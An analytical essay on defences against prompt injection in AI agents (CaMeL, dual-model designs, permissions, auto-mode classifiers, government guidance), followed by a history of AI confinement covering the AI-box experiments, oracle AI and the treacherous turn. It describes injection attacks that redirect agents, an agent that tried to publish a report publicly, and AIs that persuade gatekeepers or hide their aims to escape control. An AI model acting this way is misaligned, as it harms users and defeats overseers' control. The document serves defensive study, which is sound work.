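OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to the scams that people face online. Measured success rates for these attacks have fallen steeply since then. GPT-Red's predecessor also discovered attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning. They succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI reran human-written attacks from the Gray Swan competition on GPT-5.6, none truly succeeded. Those attacks were a fixed list, but they had worked on earlier models.

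These improvements are large, and they may extend to some false claims. GPT-Red used a false identity against the vending machine, so training on its attacks can teach other models to distrust unsupported claims of authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested only models older than GPT-5.6, and a newer model might do much better than the 96.7% figure suggests. But training can only teach an agent to doubt a claimed approval or look for confirmation. The agent would still need to find out whether the head of department approved this particular refund.

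OpenAI's view has changed less than its results have. Seven months after the company's warning about Atlas, the GPT-Red paper still describes robustness as "far from solved".

Users can remove some of the ambiguity by stating what an agent may not do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 100 email threads that each contained one authorised request and one unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of threads, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, both rates fell to zero. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%, so even an explicit limit did not always work when only the model enforced it.

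## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A limit that only the model enforces fails when an attacker deceives the model. Ordinary software can enforce the same limit without interpreting the attacker's text. For example, a mail provider refuses to send messages for an agent whose access token is read-only. Designers who take this approach assume that some hostile message will eventually deceive the model, and try to ensure that the agent still cannot do what the attacker wants, such as send a file or pay an invoice.

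### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores the text and passes messages between the two models.

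Suppose the user asks for a summary of the inbox. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the messages. The controller stores them under a name, such as "variable 1", and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize variable 1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as variable 2, and displays variable 2 on the privileged model's command.

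A stranger's email can still deceive the quarantined model into writing a false summary. But that model cannot open files or send mail, and the model that can do those things never reads the email.

The quarantined model's answer must not reach the privileged model either, because it could contain a copy of the attack. Willison allows an exception for answers from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list. He later described a related design from a June 2025 paper, in which a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether the file is relevant. Hostile text in a file could cause that file to be wrongly included or left out, but could not pass on an instruction.

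Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker could also use the summary to persuade the user to copy private data to a website. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Conffab, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, and recommends building more restricted agents instead.

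### CaMeL, step by step

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in Willison's design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he asked for, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though its plan hasn't changed.

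The researchers' own system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, described it as the first defence against prompt injection he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. If a user asks the inbox assistant to find the accountant's latest email and send her the tax record it requests, CaMeL would work like this:

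1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program fetches the email, extracts the accountant's address and the name of the record, fetches the record and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to a reading model that has no tools and must return a particular kind of answer, such as an email address.
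3. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might always allow the program to read mail, but allow it to send mail only to trusted recipients. If the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

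The planning model finishes writing the program before the agent reads any mail. If the user asks only for a summary, the program contains no step for sending mail, and nothing in the forty messages can add one.

The labels follow a long-established method in computer security called information-flow control. Let S(x) be the set of sources of a value x, and R(x) the set of people who may read it. In the usual form of this method, a value z computed from x and y has these labels:

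S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y)

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

A value computed from two others has all of their sources, and only people who may read both of them may read it. For example, if only the user and the accountant may read a tax record, and anyone may read a newsletter, then only the user and the accountant may read a summary of the two. A policy can then stop the agent from sending that summary to anyone else, even if text in the newsletter persuades the agent to try.

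The labels in CaMeL are called capabilities, Hardy's term for the tickets that could have protected Tymshare's billing file. CaMeL first turns the user's request into a program, which separates the user's wishes from a stranger's text in a way that an ordinary agent does not. The reading model has a simpler job than the planner, so it could be a small model on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the planning model would then never see the mail.

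### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that an agent's tool calls always stay within a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. For a single agent, CaMeL provides this guarantee even if an attacker completely controls what the reading model writes. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes an attacker who can change only the value stored in a variable, and the policies then have to deal with that value.

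The guarantee does not ensure that the agent's information is true. Untrusted content can still influence which of the plan's existing branches the program follows, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a travel refund if an email shows that the head of department approved it. The plan contains a branch that pays the refund, and an email with a false approval can lead the program to take that branch.

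The CaMeL paper acknowledges that the system does not fully solve prompt injection. Users have to specify and maintain the policies, and may get tired of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, with task performance comparable to an undefended agent's. AgentDojo uses a fixed list of attacks, but that matters less for CaMeL than for a filter, because CaMeL does not have to recognise an attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks and found that most either made the agent much less useful or remained insecure, although some that restricted the agent's actions protected it.

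Peters-Gill and colleagues used a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent divides each task among two to four specialised agents. They tried 949 attacks on each model, with and without CaMeL on every agent.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
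| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The researchers set no security policies, so these results show the effect of the fixed plan alone. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks came only from AgentDojo's fixed list.

### The cost in usefulness

Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran 112 harmless professional tasks from another test, AssetOpsBench. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

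The planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, so the researchers had to describe the format of every tool's results in advance. They consider this a modest job that developers need to do only once. A harder problem is that people often do not know what a task involves until they have read the material. If a user tells an agent to "deal with this email", a planner that cannot see the email has little to plan with. Ma and colleagues found that attacks also succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action.

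Stronger models generally lost less, probably because they write better plans. The loss also depends on the test and the design. The strict tracking that Choi and colleagues tested made an agent fail at most of its harmless tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) compared several defences and found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than filters or changes to the prompt.

### Losing the labels between agents

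In every attack that got past CaMeL in the multi-agent test, one agent included untrusted text in a request to another agent. The second agent then treated the whole request as if its user had written it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database agent retrieved the details, which included a hostile instruction, and the coordinating agent had them summarised. The instruction did not change either agent's plan. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

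They proved that if agents can pass information from their tools to one another, any system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data can end up with a plan that depends on that data. Protecting each agent separately is therefore not enough.

Multi-CaMeL resembles the parameterised query that protects databases. An agent sends its instructions and any data from tools through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects an instruction that contains tool data. The data keeps its labels when it reaches the next agent. No attack in the test succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and on AssetOpsBench it reduced task completion by only another 3.2 points on average.

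### Narrow permissions and separate accounts

Developers can also limit an ordinary agent without redesigning it. In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published guidance on how to do this, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, withdrawing extra permissions as soon as a sub-task ends, and replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete.

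*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes how to apply such limits through an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to everything on a computer. The agent runs in a compartment that holds capabilities only for the functions its task requires. The model still sees the full list of functions, but it can use only those for which the compartment holds a capability. In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, the researchers took the permitted functions for each task from the benchmark's reference solution. A real inbox has no reference solution, so a person or a program has to work out the right permissions from the user's request.

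Even perfectly chosen permissions leave some risk. An agent answering an email must be able to send mail, and an attacker can try to misuse that permission until the task ends. Short-lived credentials would have made the tokens stolen from Drift and Context.ai less useful, but they do little to stop a hostile email that takes effect within seconds. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker could exploit an approval that should no longer apply.

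A separate account for the agent makes its actions easier to trace and lets an organisation cancel its access without locking out the user. The agencies recommend that every agent have its own identity and keys. An agent with its own mailbox would also have no access to years of private correspondence or to the user's password-reset links. But the inbox assistant has to read the user's mailbox, and sharing that mailbox with the agent's account exposes the mail again.

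The agencies illustrate another weakness with an imaginary purchasing agent that has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then exploits the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The records correctly attribute the changes and payments to the agent, but because the company trusts the agent, they look legitimate and nobody notices for some time.

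### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

A sandbox protects what is outside it from commands run inside it. But an access token inside the sandbox still gives access to its account, as the exposed OpenClaw containers showed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Many sandboxes also restrict which network addresses the agent can contact. This blocks the simplest way to steal data, which is to have the agent send it straight to the attacker's own server. Willison recommended a similar restriction in 2023 for the links and images an assistant displays.

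Attackers can still get an agent to send data to a permitted site, as researchers demonstrated with Salesforce's agent, Claude Cowork and coding agents on GitHub. If outsiders also use that site, the software would have to check the receiving account as well as the site.

The equivalent for email is a list of permitted recipients. Such a list would have stopped Varonis's test agent from sending out credentials, but it might not have stopped the invoice fraud of 22 October.

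### How often people approve without reading

When rules are not enough to determine whether an action is acceptable, the agent usually asks the user. Willison predicted in 2023 that this would fail. Users want an assistant to spare them tedious work, so he expected them to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

Frequent permission requests seem to make people less careful. In an Anthropic experiment with planted dangerous commands, developers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, though tiredness may explain some of that decline. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

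Many users avoid some or all permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that asking once about a whole plan gets more attention than asking about each command, although it doesn't prove that users would notice an attack, since they may reject plans because they want the work done differently. Timing also matters, because an agent that has already read a hostile message may describe its next action misleadingly, as the products in Choi and colleagues' tests did. CaMeL's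 plan is complete before any such message can influence it.

### Automatic checks in place of approval

Auto mode has been Claude Code's default since August, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also use it by default. The classifier in auto mode blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if Claude cannot make progress.

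In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed only six of the dangerous commands that people refused, so requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. But anyone paying attention should have recognised these commands as dangerous. The experiment did not test decisions that depend on something only the user knows, such as whether they meant to pay a particular supplier.

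Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Claude took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to use, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. In one case inside the company, which involved no attacker, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

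OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. In Trajectory Labs' test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review.

An automatic check isn't affected by fatigue, but an attacker can deceive it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to get past auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic has instructed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside service, but this works only if the classifier correctly identifies what an action does. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems that serve customers.

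### What official bodies advise

The six agencies' guidance is stricter than the default settings of most personal agents. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also suggests considering whether a simpler solution would be enough, or whether the task is necessary. Like the Dutch authority's warning about OpenClaw, this advice would rule out giving an agent an ordinary work mailbox.

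For organisations that do use agents, the agencies recommend several further limits:

- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and the agent has no say in this. Examples include deleting critical records, resetting systems and sending data out over the network.
- Agents cannot change their own permissions. This rule would have blocked the attack in which AWS's Kiro rewrote its own settings.
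- Agents use only approved versions of approved tools, and cannot alter the logs that record their actions.
- Organisations start with limited access and expand it gradually, with a way to reverse mistakes.

The guidance does not rank these measures by how well they work, and some of its other suggestions, such as filters for prompt injection, depend on software that adaptive attackers have repeatedly bypassed. People asked to approve all outgoing traffic could get so many requests that they stop reading them. The agencies' most useful advice may be to assume that agents will behave unexpectedly, and to put containing them and being able to undo their actions ahead of efficiency.

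The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, had warned in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully preventable. In a statement on 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, but wrote that security and oversight must develop alongside agents' abilities.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing more detailed advice. On 8 January, its AI standards centre, CAISI, published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asking for case studies and recommendations on securing agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, continued a NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions.

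NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), also from October, defines an incident as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed it to take. This excludes an agent that follows a hostile email. The document's ten voluntary practices, mainly for developers of highly capable agents, include technical controls, monitoring, and checking containment before an agent resumes work after an incident.

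NIST (2026) covers deliberate attacks in a separate draft, released on 9 November. The draft classifies attacks on agents and the available defences, and is meant to give future standards a common vocabulary. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

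## The advice to keep AI off the network, in fiction, security practice and AI research

The six agencies advise organisations to limit what an agent can reach. The older, simpler advice was to let an AI system reach nothing outside its own computer. Novelists, security engineers and AI researchers considered versions of this idea, but with different dangers in mind. Security engineers mostly wanted to keep outsiders from getting in or private data from getting out, while AI researchers wanted to protect the world from the system itself.

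### Four stories about connected machines

Fiction shows what people feared rather than what is likely to happen, and it is hard to write an exciting story in which the safeguards work. But the connection between machines plays a different part in each of these four plots.

In *A Logic Named Joe*, Leinster (1946) imagined something like a home internet connection decades before it existed. Almost every household in the story has a "logic", a screen with keys. Each logic connects to a "tank", a building full of recorded facts and programmes that is linked to other tanks across the country. A tiny manufacturing fault gives one logic, Joe, the ability to make plans. Joe only wants to do its job well and isn't hostile. It alters the tank so that every logic will answer any question, and disables the circuits that blocked dangerous ones. People soon receive workable advice on murder, counterfeiting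 and bank robbery, and can look up their neighbours' secrets.

The network spreads a fault from one family's living room to every other home, and too much depends on it to shut it down. When the narrator, a repairman, tells a technician to shut down the tank, the technician answers that it does the computing for every business office and distributes 94% of broadcasts. "Logics *are* civilization!" he says. The repairman instead tracks down Joe, unplugs it and hides it in his cellar. Joe never commits a crime, and most of the harm comes from what people do with its answers.

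In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the American government builds a computer, Colossus, inside the Rocky Mountains and gives it control of the country's nuclear weapons. Colossus detects a similar Soviet machine, Guardian, and asks for a direct link to it, and both governments agree. The machines are soon exchanging ideas too quickly for anyone to follow, so the two leaders cut the link. Each machine then launches a nuclear missile at the other's country, and the leaders have to reconnect them.

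The link makes both machines more powerful, but they can force people to restore it only because they already control the missiles. Colossus is also physically isolated, in a sense, because the mountain around it keeps its makers from interfering with it, but this doesn't limit what it can do to them.

James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) is the only one of the four in which people deliberately isolate a machine to find out whether it is safe. According to the plot summary in Daily Kos' *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas*, the story begins on the Moon, where surveyors ask a computer network what resources are available to reshape some land. The network has recently become able to teach itself. Because it is connected to working equipment, it doesn't just answer the question but carries out its own solution, nearly killing people.

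The scientist Raymond Dyer then remembers a space station used for biological research too dangerous to do on Earth. He proposes testing the next AI, Spartacus, in the same way. Researchers put it in charge of a nearly finished orbital city, equip it with repair drones and factories, and provoke it to see whether they can still turn it off. Dark Horse's description of a comic-book version, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, calls these "escalating tests". According to Baen's description of a later edition, *Cyber Rogues*, the plan is to shut down the system and destroy the station if the tests go badly. They do go badly, and isolation protects Earth but not the people testing the AI aboard the station, some of whom die.

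In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), laws limit AI and an agency called the Turing Registry enforces them. A rich family has built two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer, as halves of a more powerful mind. Wintermute is designed to want to merge with the other half but cannot do so alone, so it relies mainly on people it recruits, including a damaged former soldier and a computer hacker. After the merger, the combined mind extends across the entire worldwide computer network.

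### The confinement problem

Security engineers had a more ordinary worry, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Many customers then shared one computer, and a customer might want to run another person's program on private data. Lampson asked how the customer could be sure the program would not pass the data to the program's owner. The program did not have to be intelligent, because the danger came from whoever had written it. Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of confinement, published two years later, describes the same problem.

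Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds. A program might store the data where another program could read it. It might hide information in a message it was allowed to send, such as the customer's bill. Or it might use what he called a covert channel, which was never meant for communication. For example, a program affects how busy the computer is, which another program may be able to observe.

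The simplest solution was to forbid the program from calling any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because useful programs depend on others. He allowed a confined program to call programs that the customer trusted, and required any others it called to be confined too. His paper already contains the main difficulty of the later debate about AI, which is that total isolation is easy to define but an isolated program can do very little.

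Covert channels are hard to remove completely, so engineers also try to slow them down. In 1985, the US Department of Defense's criteria for secure computers treated a covert channel carrying less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Such a limit may protect a large archive but do little to protect the key that decrypts it. At one bit per second, a one-megabyte document would take about three months to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key only about two minutes.

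### Air gaps and Stuxnet

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from all outside networks. Organisations use air gaps to protect military secrets, industrial machinery and anything else where a break-in could be disastrous. A remote attacker can't connect to an air-gapped system, and malicious software inside it can't send files out over the internet.

People still have to move information across an air gap. Engineers bring in software updates and new instructions and take out results, often on a USB drive or a laptop. An air gap therefore replaces a constant connection with one that exists only when somebody carries something in.

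Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, showed that a determined attacker can reach systems that are kept off the internet. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where the control systems were not connected to the internet, but the worm could spread on USB drives. Once it reached the right industrial controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Journalists and researchers widely attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged a role.

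The air gap still made the attack much harder. The attackers could not rely on sending Stuxnet instructions once it was inside, so they had to build in everything it needed, including detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. They also couldn't control where it spread. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, most in Iran but many in other countries. Few criminals could have afforded such an operation. Although Stuxnet is good evidence that an air gap can fail against a wealthy government, it gives little reason to think air gaps are useless.

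Stuxnet also did not test whether an air gap can contain an intelligent system, because the Iranian engineers were trying to keep an attack out. The people who carried the infected drives presumably did not know what was on them, whereas in AI boxing the people at the boundary know that the system may be dangerous.

### The case for isolating an AI system

In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy adapted Lampson's problem to AI. He asked how to keep an intelligent system from exchanging information with the outside world, through either permitted or covert channels, unless the people responsible had authorised it. By then, researchers had been arguing about the idea for decades. The case for isolation can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

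1. An advanced AI system may have aims that its makers did not intend, and they may be unable to tell in advance.
2. The system can affect the outside world only through some connection to it, such as a network, a machine or a person.
3. Its makers can remove every connection except one narrow channel, and watch that channel.
4. They can examine whatever comes through the channel, use what is safe and reject the rest.

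They can therefore study the system and benefit from its work without exposing the world to serious danger, at least until they know whether to trust it.

This argument does not depend on solving the difficult problem of giving a machine the right aims. It also matches how people ordinarily handle other dangerous things, such as the biological research that inspires Dyer's plan in Hogan's novel. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) attributes a version of it to the nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler believed that machines more intelligent than people were coming and would be a threat, but that rules or physical confinement would let people examine the machines' results and use them safely.

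Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, disagreed and called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with only a limited data connection to masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over a few years, he argued, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally free them.

At that speed, five years of thought would take less than three minutes of the masters' time. If a master spent one minute reading an answer, the prisoner would have almost two years to prepare the next one. Vinge considered this the weaker kind of superhuman intelligence, since the prisoner thinks faster than a human but no better. The example therefore relies on a relatively weak assumption about the machine's abilities.

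Vinge's thought experiment assumes that the masters are willing to act on advice they cannot fully assess. If they asked only for facts they could check, extra thinking time would help the prisoner much less. The experiment also leaves out any monitoring beyond the masters' own judgement. It casts doubt on premise 4, that people can safely sort good outputs from bad, when a very fast mind is free to choose what it writes. It doesn't show that the premise fails for every system or every kind of question.

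### The AI-box experiments

The objection that people can be persuaded became famous through games organised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Some people had told him that a sealed computer with a single text channel would be safe, because nothing an AI could write would make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private online chat while one of them played the gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and he would pay the gatekeeper if the gatekeeper had not released him by the end.

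Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July 2002, with $20. Both let Yudkowsky out. The two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time. After the second, Yudkowsky wrote a detailed protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment. He said he had voluntarily followed the part that applied to him in both games.

Under the protocol, the gatekeeper must keep talking until time is up but can refuse to release the AI for any reason, even a bad one. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the right words does not count. If the gatekeeper asks to test something the AI has supposedly invented, the person playing the AI decides how the test turns out.

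Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who had offered larger sums, in some cases thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two, and then stopped. He thought these opponents were mostly curious and, unlike his two earlier opponents, did not sincerely believe that no AI could persuade them. Other people have played, with mixed results. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage describes two games played to find out whether an earlier win had been luck, both of which the gatekeeper won.

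The games were meant to refute the claim that nothing anyone could write would persuade a determined gatekeeper. A single honest win is enough to do that, even though the players were not a representative sample. If an ordinary person can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper in two hours, it would be unwise to assume that a much more capable machine never could.

The results are nearly useless for estimating how often a real gatekeeper would give in. Yudkowsky won three of his five games. Even if his opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers, that result would be consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. In fact, he chose the first two for their opinions and the others for their offers of money. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

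The game also differs from a real case in ways that could make a real gatekeeper either more or less likely to release the AI. A gatekeeper who gave in lost at most a small sum in the first two games, whereas a real one might endanger many lives and would have more reason to refuse. But a real AI might be able to actually provide something valuable, such as a cure for a disease, rather than just pretend to. The protocol also gives one person sole authority to release the AI, which a careful organisation would never do. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a gatekeeper who could physically release the AI but had no right to. He did not have time to run them.

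### Why the secrecy matters

The players agreed to reveal only the result of the conversation unless both consented to reveal more. In an email entitled *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), Yudkowsky explained that he did not want people to read a transcript and conclude that they would not have been convinced. He thought this would be harder for them to believe if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper.

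He had a point, because an argument aimed at one person may look weak to others, who can easily feel immune when they read it afterwards. But the secrecy also prevents readers from checking what the result means. A gatekeeper might have given in to an argument that a real AI could use, or to one that worked only because everyone knew it was a game. We would learn little about AI boxing from the second kind. Readers must also trust that the players followed the rules. There is no particular reason to suspect cheating, and several gatekeepers would have had to go along with it, but outsiders can't read the conversations to rule it out.

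Accounts differ even on the public details. In the 2002 account, Yudkowsky was to pay the gatekeeper if he failed. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a much later web page that he helped write, describes a bet in which the gatekeeper staked $20 and Yudkowsky staked nothing. The gatekeeper lost and paid. A published record would have settled this small difference.

Secrecy also has a practical drawback. If designers knew what had persuaded the gatekeepers, they might be able to train people to resist it or change the procedure so that it no longer worked. As a partial remedy, Hal Finney, a computer scientist who followed the experiments, suggested that gatekeepers answer questions in public before the private conversation. Others could then see how firmly the gatekeepers intended to refuse and give them reasons to keep the AI in the box. Readers would know how hard it had been to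 change a gatekeeper's mind, though not what had changed it.

### Replies to the persuasion objection

Defenders of isolation can accept that people are persuadable and separate the job of reading the AI's answers from the authority to change its connections, so that persuading the reader is not enough to get the AI online. They can also restrict the answers. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines an "oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper discusses precautions such as physical isolation and resetting the system between questions. Resetting would make it harder for the oracle to carry a plan from one conversation to the next.

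Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considered an even narrower oracle that answers only yes or no. Such an answer leaves almost no room for persuasion. In n answers, the oracle can choose between at most

2^n

possible messages. One answer gives it two choices, and 20 answers give it about a million. A person could examine the consequences of both possible answers to a single question before asking it, but nobody could do this for a million combinations. The restriction is therefore strongest when people ask few questions and decide in advance what they will do with each answer.

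Bostrom also suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all the oracles agree. The comparison would catch a deception that appeared in only one oracle. It would work less well if the oracles shared a hidden aim or could predict one another's answers.

These measures reduce the number of decisions that human weakness can affect, but they do not remove the weakness. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Their precautions also make the system less useful, which is a second objection to isolation.

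### Whether an isolated system can be useful

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* points out that developers could easily stop an AI from affecting the world by burying the computer in concrete and never going near it. The AI would then be "safe, but useless", because people want to build it to cure diseases or invent new technology, and to do that they have to let its ideas out and act on them.

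The page illustrates this with a woman called Alice, the only person the AI may talk to. If the AI is to produce technology that no human could invent, Alice will have to carry out instructions she does not fully understand. The AI can then, in effect, act in the world through her. Unlike the argument about persuasion, this one applies even if Alice is impossible to manipulate and never considers releasing the AI, because her job is to put its plans into practice.

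The philosopher David Chalmers had reached a similar point in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He considered creating advanced AI inside a simulated world, with no information passing in or out. If information about the real world leaked in, the AI might learn enough about its makers to influence them. But a completely leakproof system would be pointless, because people could not observe it. Any observation lets some information out, and acting on that information would give the system an effect on the world.

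The objection is strong for inventions that nobody can understand, but it does not apply to some useful answers that are hard to find and easy to check. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, and if the checker is sound, even an ill-intentioned AI can't get a false theorem past it. Yampolskiy similarly recommended asking oracles "safe questions", which people could answer without the machine's help if they had enough time and computing power.

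A new medicine is harder to check. Researchers can test it on cells, animals and volunteers, but only for particular effects over a limited time, so the tests can show that it helps patients without revealing everything else it does. The usefulness of an isolated AI therefore depends on how much of its work people or simple software can check thoroughly. The page's broader claim, that any useful output gives up the safety of the box, is too strong.

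### Testing a system before releasing it

Isolation could also be temporary. The people who argued with Yudkowsky wanted to keep the AI in its box only until they were convinced it was safe. Chalmers saw a simulated world as a sensible place to begin, where people could watch how the systems behaved and then decide whether to give them access to the real world. Hogan's characters put Spartacus on a space station for the same purpose.

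Bostrom's objection to this plan was that an AI with harmful aims that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well during the tests, because good behaviour would get it released. It might act on its real aims only once people could no longer stop it, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". The tests could therefore expose an AI that misbehaved in the box, but they could not distinguish a safe AI from one that was hiding its aims.

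Isolated testing is still useful because it can reveal systems that are careless, confused or not capable enough to hide their aims, and a failure in isolation does much less harm than one outside it. The argument applies only to an AI that understands it is being tested and can plan for what happens afterwards. The makers of such an AI need other evidence before they release it, which might come from a way to examine its aims directly.

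Bostrom divided methods for controlling AI into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, and includes boxing, deliberately restricting its abilities, and "tripwires" that shut it down if it behaves suspiciously. Motivation selection tries to give the system aims that would make it safe even without such limits. He recommended boxing as an additional precaution but called capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". Unless people intended to keep the system isolated forever, they would eventually have to get its aims right.

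### Competitors who do not isolate theirs

Even perfect isolation protects the world only from the isolated system. If connected systems are more useful, a company or country that isolates its AI may lose to one that does not. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* argues that if one company isolated its AI, an AI built by someone more reckless would gain control of the future.

In 1993 Vinge had made a related argument about built-in rules and legal bans rather than physical isolation. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. He expected competition to defeat legal bans too, because every advance in automation brought such large economic and military advantages that forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

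Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this kind of worry into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in the model has a level of ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

c − s

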